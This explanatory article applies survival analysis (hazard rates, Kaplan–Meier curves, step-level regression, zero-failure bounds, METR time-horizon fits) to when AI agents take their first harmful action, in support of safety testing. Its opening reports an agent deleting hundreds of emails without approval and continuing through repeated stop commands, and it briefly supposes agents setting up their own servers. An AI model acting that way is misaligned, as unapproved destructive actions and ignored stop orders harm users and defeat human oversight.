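# Hazard-rate and survival models for the timing of harmful actions in AI agent runs

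## What hazard and survival mean for an agent's run

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Medical researchers use it to study the time from an operation to a death, and engineers use it to study the time until a machine part fails. In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by taking one action after another, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The event is usually a lapse, such as the first harmful action, and time is measured in the agent's steps. This is of practical interest because developers test agents on fairly short tasks but users let them work for much longer, and it is not obvious how much can be learned about the long runs from the short tests.

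In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told. Willison (2026) reproduces her account on his blog. The agent had worked well on a small practice inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. The instruction to wait was lost in the process, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" within about three minutes, and then ran to the computer. The OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

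Yue attributes the failure to compaction, but her diagnosis is incomplete. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand and still wonders whether she missed one. Even so, the episode has the features that matter for timing: a long stretch in which nothing went wrong, a change partway through, and then a first unsafe action at a particular step.

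### The terms, on the inbox run

A *run* is the agent's whole sequence of actions on one task, here from Yue's request until Yue reached the computer. A *step* is one action in the run, usually a single command or tool call. For example, searching the inbox for 20 messages is one step, and moving a batch of them to the trash is another.

The *event* is whatever the analyst chooses to time. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on safety filters that check an agent's actions before they run, uses the earliest action whose execution would cause a concrete hazard, and excludes actions that merely look sensitive. By that standard, the event here is the first command that removed a message without Yue's approval. The earlier search doesn't count, and neither does the compaction, which deleted nothing, though it may well have made a deletion more likely. The time to a first event doesn't reflect anything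 that happened afterward, including the hundreds of further deletions, so it doesn't measure how severe the harm became.

Let T be the step at which the event happens. The *hazard* at step t is the chance that the event happens there, if it has not happened before:

h(t) = Pr(T = t, given that T ≥ t)

So h(35) is the chance that the first unapproved deletion comes at step 35, among runs that have gone 34 steps without one. The *survival probability* S(t) is the chance that the event has not happened by the end of step t, or Pr(T > t). (Some textbooks use T ≥ t instead, which shifts S(t) by one step.) For a run of K steps, the *risk per run* is 1 − S(K), the chance of at least one unapproved deletion during the run.

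Often the event has not happened by the time observation stops. If Yue had closed the session after 25 steps with every message still in place, we would know only that T is greater than 25. Statisticians call such a run *censored*. A step budget, the largest number of steps a run may take, censors every run that reaches it without an event. In safety testing, censored runs can easily make up most of the data. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which counts repeated answers to a single prompt rather than steps, gives the example of a model that produces an unsafe answer one time in a million and a tester who can sample only ten answers per prompt. If the answers are independent, the tester would see an unsafe answer for only about one prompt in 100,000.

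When the agent hands over its list of suggestions and stops, that ending is a *competing event* rather than censoring, because the run is over and an unapproved deletion can no longer happen in it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes treating all agent runs this way, with several possible endings competing at each step and censoring only when a run reaches its budget.

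### From hazards to survival

To get through three steps without an event, an agent has to get through the first, then the second having got through the first, then the third having got through both. The chance of doing all this is the product of the separate chances, and the same goes for any number of steps:

S(K) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(K))

Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, attributes this result to the "product law of probability". It needs no further assumption, not even that the steps are independent, because each h(t) is conditional on no event so far and so already includes any effect of earlier steps on later ones.

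A small invented case makes this easy to check. Take 1,000 inbox runs. Nothing happens at step 1, after which compaction strikes half of the runs. Runs with compaction have a 40 percent chance of an unapproved deletion at each later step, and runs without it have none. At step 2, 200 of the 500 compacted runs go wrong, so h(2) is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. That leaves 800 runs, of which 300 are compacted. At step 3, 120 of those go wrong, so h(3) is 120 out of 800, or 15 percent. Counting directly, 680 of the 1,000 runs are still clean, and the product agrees: 1 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. These steps are about as far from independent as steps can be. (Between steps 2 and 3 the hazard fell although no run became safer, because the risky runs drop out first; Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves fitted across many tasks cannot separate this effect from a real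 decline.)

Independence and a constant rate are needed only to replace every h(t) with a single number p, which turns the product into (1 − p)^K. In the example, using the 20 percent from step 2 again at step 3 gives a survival probability of 64 percent instead of 68. This error is small over one step but may not stay small over several hundred.

### A Kaplan–Meier curve by hand

Hazards have to be estimated from data, and the data contain censored runs. Kaplan and Meier's 1958 paper, *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, gives a method for handling such cases, including patients who move away during a study and vacuum tubes that someone breaks during a test. Their example shows why the incomplete cases can't just be dropped. Testers watch 100 items for two years, and 70 fail in the first year and 15 of the remaining 30 in the second. They watch another 1,000 items for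 only one year, and 750 fail. Dropping the 250 items that were still working when their year ended leaves 15 two-year survivors out of 850, or 1.8 percent, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Their method calculates the share that survives each year and multiplies the two. In the first year 280 of 1,100 items survive, and in the second 15 of 30 do, so an estimated 12.7 percent last two years.

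The same procedure works on agent runs. Suppose ten runs of an inbox agent each have a budget of 20 steps. In five of them, the agent deletes something without approval, at steps 3, 6, 6, 12 and 17. In three more, the connection drops after steps 5, 9 and 15, with nothing deleted. The last two reach step 20 with no unapproved deletion. At each step where an unapproved deletion occurs, the analyst counts the runs still under observation that had none before that step, calculates the share that complete the step without one, and multiplies these shares together.

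| Step | Runs still at risk | Events | Share getting through | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.675 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.54 |
| 17 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.36 |

The table counts the run that broke off after step 5 among the ten runs at step 3 but not among those at step 6, so the second row has eight runs instead of nine. That run contributes only its five clean steps. The curve is flat between the listed steps, so a plot looks like a descending staircase.

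The estimated risk over 20 steps is therefore 64 percent. Counting the interrupted runs as safe would have given 50 percent (5 in 10), and leaving them out would have given 71 percent (5 in 7).

Ten runs do not give a precise estimate. The variance formula in Kaplan and Meier's paper gives the final 0.36 a standard error of about 0.19, and more than half of the variance comes from the single event at step 17, when only three runs remained. This is typical of the right-hand end of such curves, where few runs are left. The curve stops at step 20 because Kaplan and Meier leave the estimate undefined beyond the longest observation if that observation is censored. For any later step, the ten runs only put the survival probability between 0 and 0.36, and narrowing that range requires an assumption about the shape of the hazard.

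The method itself assumes that censoring is unrelated to when the event would have occurred, an assumption that Kaplan and Meier warn "deserves careful scrutiny". A budget fixed in advance or a random network fault causes little trouble. But if a user stops runs when the agent starts to look reckless, the censored runs are the ones closest to a deletion, and the estimated survival curve will be too high. The analyst cannot detect this from the step counts and event-or-censored labels alone, and also needs information about why each run ended.

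### A regression with one row per step

A Kaplan–Meier curve describes a group of runs but does not explain why some go wrong sooner. Cox's 1972 paper brought explanatory variables into the analysis, and its version for discrete time suits agents well, since their steps are discrete to begin with. The model is a logistic regression for the hazard:

log( h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ) = α(t) + βx

Here α(t) is a separate constant for each step, x is a feature of the run, and β measures how strongly that feature shifts the odds of the event. If there are several features, each has its own x and β.

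To fit it, the analyst gives every run one row for each step at which it was still at risk. The outcome column holds 0 for a step without the event and 1 for the step where it happens. Here are two of the ten runs, with an invented column for whether compaction has occurred yet:

| Run | Step | Compaction yet? | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
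| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Run 2 broke off after step 5, so its rows end there, and none of them holds a 1. Censoring requires no other treatment. The ten runs together make 113 rows, five of which hold a 1. With only the step constants in the model, the fitted hazards are the same fractions as before (2 out of 8 at step 6, for example), and multiplying together one minus each hazard gives the Kaplan–Meier curve again. With one constant for all steps, which is the simplest form of the constant-rate assumption, the fitted hazard is 5 out of 113, or 4.4 percent a step.

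Each step has its own row, which can record features that change during a run, such as whether compaction has happened, how many errors the agent has met, and whether it has already tried something forbidden. If the hazard is 1 percent before compaction and compaction multiplies the odds by 20, the hazard afterwards is about 17 percent. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) includes changing features in related survival models of conversations, such as how far each new prompt has moved in meaning from the previous one. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) fits the logistic version to 84,540 runs of a 20-step task, with features that stay fixed throughout each run.

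Ordinary logistic regression software gives the right estimates even though it treats rows from the same run as independent, when in fact they depend on one another. *Discrete Time Models* (Rodríguez) and *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) both address this. By the product rule, which doesn't assume independence, the chance of an event at exactly step 3 is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3). A logistic regression that treats the three rows as independent multiplies the same three numbers, so the likelihoods are the same.

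Forecasting is harder because the analyst can look up when compaction happened in a finished run but not in a new one, so predicting survival to step 200 requires a second model of when compaction will happen. If none of the test runs was long enough to trigger compaction, the compaction column contains only zeros and the analyst can't estimate β from the data. Yue's practice inbox would presumably have produced a table like that.

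### What a pass or fail score leaves out

Agent benchmarks typically report how each run ended, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, but give little information about when the trouble started. Survival analysis separates *whether* a failure happens from *when*, in Li and colleagues' terms. Suppose two agents each get 100 test runs with a budget of 20 steps per run, and each fails in 30 of them. Both score 70 percent. The first agent's failures all come in the first two steps, and its other 70 runs each go 18 more steps without one, 1,260 steps in all. The second agent has no failures until step 15, and all 30 come in the last five or six steps. This difference matters to someone about to give these agents 200-step tasks, because the second agent's hazard was 6 or 7 percent per step when the budget ended the test.

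## From risk per step to risk per run: a worked example

Agents with the same score on a short test can pose very different risks in long runs. Suppose a tester runs each of three hypothetical agents on a large set of tasks, with one 20-step run per task, and finds an unsafe action in about 2 percent of each agent's runs.

Agent A has a hazard of 0.001 at every step of every run. Agent B is perfectly safe on 98 percent of tasks, but the other 2 percent contain some temptation, such as a password left in a file, and there its hazard is 0.2 per step. Agent C is the same as A until step 500, when its hazard rises to 0.003. The product rule gives the risk per run at any length:

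| Steps | Agent A (constant) | Agent B (a few risky tasks) | Agent C (late rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 2.0% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.0% | 86.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 2.0% | 99.3% |

A's chance of completing 2,000 steps without a harmful action is 0.999^2000, or 13.5 percent. C's is 0.999^500 × 0.997^1500, or 0.7 percent. With B, only about 1 percent of the runs on risky tasks have no harmful action after 20 steps (0.8^20), so another 1,980 steps barely change the share of runs with one.

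The step numbers in the test log help a little in telling A from B. In 300 test runs, each agent would have about six unsafe runs. About four of B's six unsafe actions would fall in the first five steps, while A's would be spread evenly over all 20. A would have four or more that early only about 4 percent of the time, so such a log would be moderate evidence against a constant hazard. But no 20-step test, however large, can separate A from C, because they do not differ until step 500.

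C's sudden jump is artificial, though a long run can bring changes that a short one doesn't, such as compaction. A hazard can also rise gradually. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model in which an agent may make a hidden error at any step, which may later cause a failure unless the agent repairs it. Suppose a clean run has a 3 percent chance of a hidden error at each step, an existing error has a 5 percent chance of causing a failure at each later step, and the agent never repairs anything. The hazard then rises from zero at step 1 to 1.6 percent at step 20, and later approaches 3 percent. A constant rate fitted to the first 20 steps would be about 1 percent, a third of the eventual hazard.

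A constant, independent rate can be far off for real agents, though the data here measure success rather than safety. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares agents' results on separate subtasks with their results on chains of the same subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the separate subtasks on average. If the subtasks were independent, it would pass about 35 percent of chains of 20, but it passed 72.7 percent. For chains of two, pooled over several models, the prediction was almost exactly right (84.4 percent against 84.3), so results on short chains would not have revealed the gap. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate result in a chain.

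### Why B's average hazard falls

Suppose B does 10,000 tasks, 200 of them risky. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Step | Runs still clean | Of these, on risky tasks | First unsafe actions at this step | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 0.40% |
| 2 | 9,960 | 160 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 9,882 | 82 | 16.4 | 0.17% |
| 10 | 9,827 | 27 | 5.4 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 9,803 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.006% |

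The average hazard falls by a factor of nearly 70 because the risky runs drop out first, as with the compacted runs in the earlier inbox example. No individual run becomes safer. A run on a risky task has the same 20 percent hazard at step 20 as at step 1.

Demographers know this effect well. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", each with a constant rate, would produce the same curve, so the fall doesn't show that individuals become less likely to reoffend. B corresponds to what they call the mover-stayer model, in which one group is susceptible and the other immune.

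In another of their examples, a batch of machines contains some lemons, which break down at a high constant rate, and some good machines, which slowly wear out. The average failure rate falls at first, as the lemons break, and then rises. Someone who watched only the first part would see the rate fall steadily, although no machine was becoming more reliable and the good ones were getting worse. A 20-step test would show the same falling rate for an agent with a few tempting tasks and a slowly rising hazard on all the others.

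Dropout can also make a useful safeguard look harmful. Suppose a filter halves B's hazard on risky tasks, from 0.2 to 0.1. From step 7 onward, the filtered agent has a higher average hazard than the unfiltered one, because more of its risky runs are still going. Vaupel and Yashin describe the equivalent in public health, where better care for children keeps frail people alive and so raises death rates at later ages. A tester comparing two versions of an agent should therefore compare survival probabilities, not hazards late in the run. Even by that measure, this filter mostly delays harmful actions. It reduces the risk over 20 steps from 2.0 to 1.8 percent and hardly changes the risk over 2,000 steps.

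### Telling different tasks from a real decline

For another agent, D, all tasks are alike and the hazard really does fall during each run. At each step, every run of D has exactly the average hazard in the last column of B's table, which is 0.40 percent at step 1, 0.32 percent at step 2, and so on. With one run per task, B and D produce first unsafe actions at the same steps and with the same frequencies, so no statistical method can distinguish them using such data, however large the test.

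If deployment has the same mix of tasks and the same uninterrupted runs, the forecast is 2.0 percent at 2,000 steps for both B and D. The difference between them matters if either of these conditions changes. If 10 percent of real tasks are risky instead of 2 percent, B's risk per run rises to 10 percent. If a user splits a 2,000-step job into 100 sessions of 20 steps, and D's hazard returns to its starting value at the start of each session, D's risk over the whole job is 86 percent, while B's is still 2 percent.

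Running each task twice distinguishes B from D. If B goes wrong on a task, the task is almost certainly a risky one, and a second run has a 99 percent chance of going wrong too. If D goes wrong, a second run still has the usual 2 percent chance. Over 300 tasks with two runs each, B would go wrong on both runs of about six tasks, and D would usually have no such tasks.

Zhao generalizes this into a check that works however much the tasks differ. If the hazard on each task is constant, two 10-step runs involve the same total exposure as one 20-step run, so the share of tasks on which both runs are clean at step 10 should equal the share of single runs that are clean at step 20. For B, both figures are 98.0 percent. For D, the share is lower for pairs than for single runs, at 96.5 percent, because both runs in a pair go through the dangerous early steps. A higher share for pairs would indicate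 a rising hazard. Zhao's version uses success rates and the time a task takes a human, so it must also assume that a longer task is like a shorter one continued. Step-by-step logs avoid that assumption because they record each run at both lengths.

The check assumes that the two runs are independent given the task. If a tester launches both at the same moment and a server fault derails both, they agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and Zhao shows that such agreement biases the result toward a rising hazard. Pairing runs from different batches removes only the correlation within a batch. The choice of tasks to repeat can also distort the result. In one of Zhao's examples, tasks that are more likely to fail are also more likely to enter the analysis, which makes a constant hazard look like a falling one. It is safer to decide which tasks to repeat before seeing any results.

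The risky factor may also differ between runs of the same task. If compaction happens in some runs and not others, more or less at random, the two runs of a pair will often disagree, and the dropout of the compacted runs will look like a real decline in risk. To detect this, the analyst needs a record of what happened in each run, like the compaction column in the regression data.

### When only the rate at each step is available

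Sometimes an analyst has unconditional probabilities instead of hazards. Suppose a reviewer takes random steps from the logs of finished runs, labels each action safe or unsafe, and finds that at each position in the run, 1 in 1,000 actions is unsafe. This figure also counts unsafe actions in runs that had already gone wrong, so the product rule doesn't apply.

Let q(t) be the unconditional chance of an unsafe action at step t. Without any information about how the steps are related, the risk per run has these limits:

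largest q(t) ≤ risk per run ≤ q(1) + q(2) + … + q(K), or 1 if the sum is greater

The lower limit holds because every run with an unsafe action at step t is an unsafe run. The upper limit holds because the sum includes every unsafe run at least once, and more than once if the run has several unsafe actions. This upper limit is Boole's inequality. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses it to combine the error limits for each step into one for the whole run, without assuming independence.

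If the probability of an unsafe action is 0.001 at each step, the risk per run is between 0.1 and 2 percent for 20 steps, and between 0.1 and 100 percent for 2,000 steps. In the 2,000-step case, the risk would be 0.1 percent if one run in 1,000 were unsafe at every step and the others at none. It could be 100 percent if every run contained exactly two unsafe actions, with their positions spread evenly over the 2,000 steps across runs. Both cases average two unsafe actions per run, so reviewing more randomly chosen steps would not narrow the range. Recording the step at which each run's first unsafe action occurs would narrow it, because the hazards can be calculated from that data.

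Partial information about how steps depend on each other also helps in estimating the risk per run. If two steps each have a 10 percent chance of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one is 19 percent when they are uncorrelated, 14.5 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and 10 percent when it is 1. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk per run if unsafe actions tend to cluster in the same runs.

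The error goes the other way when harm requires every step to succeed, as it might if an agent had to get through several stages to set up its own servers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single hidden factor decides whether all of an agent's attempts succeed or all fail. If the factor is favorable 10 percent of the time, a tester who tries each of two stages separately finds a 10 percent success rate for each. Multiplying those rates gives a 1 percent chance of completing both stages, but the true figure is 10 percent.

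### A test with no unsafe runs

Suppose now that a tester does 300 runs of 20 steps and finds no unsafe action. The hazard need not be zero, and the usual approach is to ask how high it could be before a clean result became implausible. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with the reliability of reinforcement-learning policies, gives the upper limit after N trials without a failure as about

1 − δ^(1/N)

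where δ is the chance of error the tester accepts, here 5 percent. If the hazard is constant, and the same in all runs, each of the 6,000 clean steps counts as a trial. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/6000), or about 0.0005 per step. This seems reassuring, but over 2,000 steps a hazard of 0.0005 adds up to a risk of 63 percent.

If we don't assume a constant hazard, each of the 300 runs counts as one trial. The formula then gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on the risk within the first 20 steps. It gives no limit for step 21 onward, so an agent whose first unsafe action always came at step 21 would pass this test every time.

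The strength of the evidence depends on the length of the runs as well as the total number of steps. To lower the limit on risk over 2,000 steps to about 1 percent, a tester needs roughly 600,000 clean steps, which could come from 30,000 runs of 20 steps or 300 runs of 2,000 steps. The short runs support the 1 percent figure only if the hazard is constant, while the long runs support it even if the hazard changes during a run, because they cover all 2,000 steps. Short runs are easier to review and to run in parallel, but they are much weaker evidence about long deployments.

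The number of different tasks the runs cover also matters. If B did 300 different tasks once each, its chance of a clean record would be about 0.25 percent. If it did 10 tasks 30 times each, the chance would be 82 percent, because most sets of 10 tasks contain no risky one. Repeating tasks helps to show whether they differ, but for a fixed number of runs it leaves fewer tasks in which to find a problem. In the 10-task case, the formula should use 10 trials, not 300, which gives an upper limit of 26 percent on the share of risky tasks.

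For very rare harms, even a large test may be uninformative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if the true rate is below a certain level, set partly by the largest number of trials the tester can run, a result of zero harms cannot count as informative evidence of safety. The paper adds that the rate depends on the scoring rule. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers will find more events, which can raise the rate enough for testing to be useful. However, the tester is then measuring borderline behavior and has to argue separately that the results are evidence about serious behavior.

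The number of deployment attempts we can allow after a clean test can also depend on whether the agent keeps its progress when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages, and a test in which the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each stage. They ask how many attempts the agent could have in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The answer is at least 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

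### The software-reliability arguments of 1993

Engineers had a similar debate about software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where some requirements allowed only one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the formula used for agent A, 1 − (1 − p)^n, with p as the chance of failure per input. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, it calculates that the expected time to see one failure in testing is about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

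Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. They also assumed a constant failure rate, and they represented near-ignorance by treating all rates as equally plausible before the test. After a clean period of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further period t is then t₀ / (t₀ + t), so the odds of another clean period of the same length are only even. After the 6,000 clean steps above, the chance of surviving a 2,000-step run is 75 percent. The 25 percent risk of failure is an average over all the rates that remain plausible, while the 63 percent in the previous calculation is an upper limit.

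A tester with good reasons for confidence can start from a more favorable belief, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief rather than on the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing. An observer who then gives it even odds of running for a million hours must already have put the chance at about 46 percent before the test.

Both papers also warn against assuming independence. Developers commonly had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which joint failures were far more frequent than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams work separately, because some inputs are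 harder than others, so a failure in one version suggests that another will fail on the same input. For the same reason, one unsafe run of agent B predicts a second on the same task.

For AI agents, the problem of impossibly long tests arises with rare catastrophes but not with common lapses, because a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per step is easy to measure. The 1993 argument also did not imply a fixed numerical boundary. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who had attributed one to them, and note that faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup and the method of judging failures can be trusted. They had already warned in 1993 that a prediction holds only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. A set of 20-step tasks may not be representative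 if users assign 2,000-step ones.

Butler and Finelli write in a footnote that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers would have to put the system into a random state typical of a given moment in the mission, test it from there, and repeat this for every moment of interest. They regarded this as hopeless for systems that were already too reliable to test. For agents it may be practical, because a tester could save the files and conversation history of long runs at step 500 and start many short tests from there. In agent C's case, 300 such tests of 20 steps would produce about 17 unsafe runs, compared with about six for tests that start at step 1. This method depends on the saved states being like those that agents reach in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need a comparable assumption for their own tests from prepared states, and they point out that the tests do not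 check it.

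## METR's task data: does the chance of failing fall as a task goes on?

The best-known results on how agents' failures depend on task length come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Survival curves fitted to these results suggest that an agent becomes less likely to fail at a task the longer it has been going. If harmful actions followed the same pattern, which these results don't test, long runs would be much safer than a constant hazard implies. For agent A in the previous section, which had a 2 percent risk over 20 steps, the forecast risk over 2,000 steps would drop from 86.5 percent to about 40 percent.

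### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. The original suite had 170 tasks, and the version that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228. To measure the length of a task, METR has skilled people attempt it, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

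log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and α and β are constants for the agent. The *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which p(t) is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

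In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude from tests of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

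METR explains that a 16-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A human-minute therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps, so a failure rate per human-minute can't be converted directly into a hazard per step.

### Ord's half-life

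Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task requires. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with length:

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

H is the 50 percent horizon, and it works like a radioactive half-life. If H is one hour, the agent completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

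Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, all of which must succeed. The exponential curve follows if the subtasks are independent, equally long and equally risky. It also follows if their lengths differ, provided the risk depends only on the total time. A 60-minute task then has the same chance of success whether we treat it as one piece, six 10-minute pieces, or one 20-minute piece and forty 1-minute pieces. Ord takes the good fit as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, since an agent that could repair a failed subtask would not have to get every one right.

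The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given the noise in the data. Across six agents, the exponential curve appeared to fit about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. Ord presented this as suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

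The human results fitted a constant hazard less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent at 12 hours. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25 percent, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so it should be about 0.4 percent. The gap between prediction and result is therefore much larger than Ord reports.

### Hamilton's refit

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for equipment that becomes more or less likely to fail with age. It adds one parameter to Ord's model, the shape k:

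S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

With k = 1 this is the exponential curve again. The hazard rises with time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Zhao gives them as between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

Here is what the shape does to an agent, or a person, with a 50 percent horizon of one hour:

| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.37 |
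|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 31% |

With k = 0.7, the hazard halves each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. The agent does better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, but worse on short ones. It would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 seconds, compared with 52 seconds with a constant hazard. The human value of k, 0.37, also comes close to the result that Ord's model missed. With a horizon of 1.5 hours, it gives a predicted success rate of 22 percent at 12 hours.

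Ord changed position within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been persuasive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the models attempted the same tasks. If something about the tasks pushes k below 1, it will do so for every model.

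The refit also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one, and each fit better for seven models. The logistic curve, read as a survival curve, also has a hazard that eventually falls, so the even split is not evidence for a constant hazard. But the curves differ widely for very reliable performance. Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic curve, and that the data cannot show which is right. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, partly because they would require many more tasks, and very short ones. This is discouraging for anyone concerned with rare failures, because even with hundreds of tasks and many models, the estimate for the 1 percent of failures depends mostly on which curve the analyst picked.

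Newer models had longer horizons but about the same k, so nearly all the improvement came from stretching the curve over time. Halving the hazard at all times doubles every horizon only if the hazard is constant, though a web version of Ord's paper, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds the claim that it does so whatever the shape of the curve. With k = 0.7, halving the hazard multiplies every horizon by 2.7, and cutting it by 38 percent is enough to double them.

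### Whether the hazard falls within a run

METR's data do not show how the hazard changes during a task, although Ord's title describes it as declining "as a task goes on". Each attempt yields only a pass or a fail on the whole task. The short end of the curve comes from short tasks and the long end from different, longer tasks. Using the curve to describe how the hazard changes during a typical run therefore requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as risky as a one-hour task.

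A mixture of riskier and safer tasks would also produce a falling hazard, as with agent B. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. It takes little variation to match Hamilton's result. Suppose the agent has a constant 75 percent chance of getting through each hour on half of all tasks, and a constant 25 percent chance on the other half. Its overall success rate is 50 percent at one hour and 16 percent at four hours, the same as for k = 0.7. At six minutes it is 92 percent instead of 87, but adding a small group of tasks that the agent fails at any length would remove most of that difference. Every Weibull curve with k below 1 is the average of some mixture of constant-hazard curves, so no value of k between 0 and 1 can rule out a constant hazard on each task.

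There is good evidence that METR's tasks differ in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin flip, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3 percent of these tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds the same pattern across 26 models. If task length alone determined the chance of success, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures. The observed figure was 83 percent.

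The differences between tasks are clearly large enough that we can't treat k as a measurement of what happens within a run. The hazard on each task could still be constant, or it could fall or rise during each attempt.

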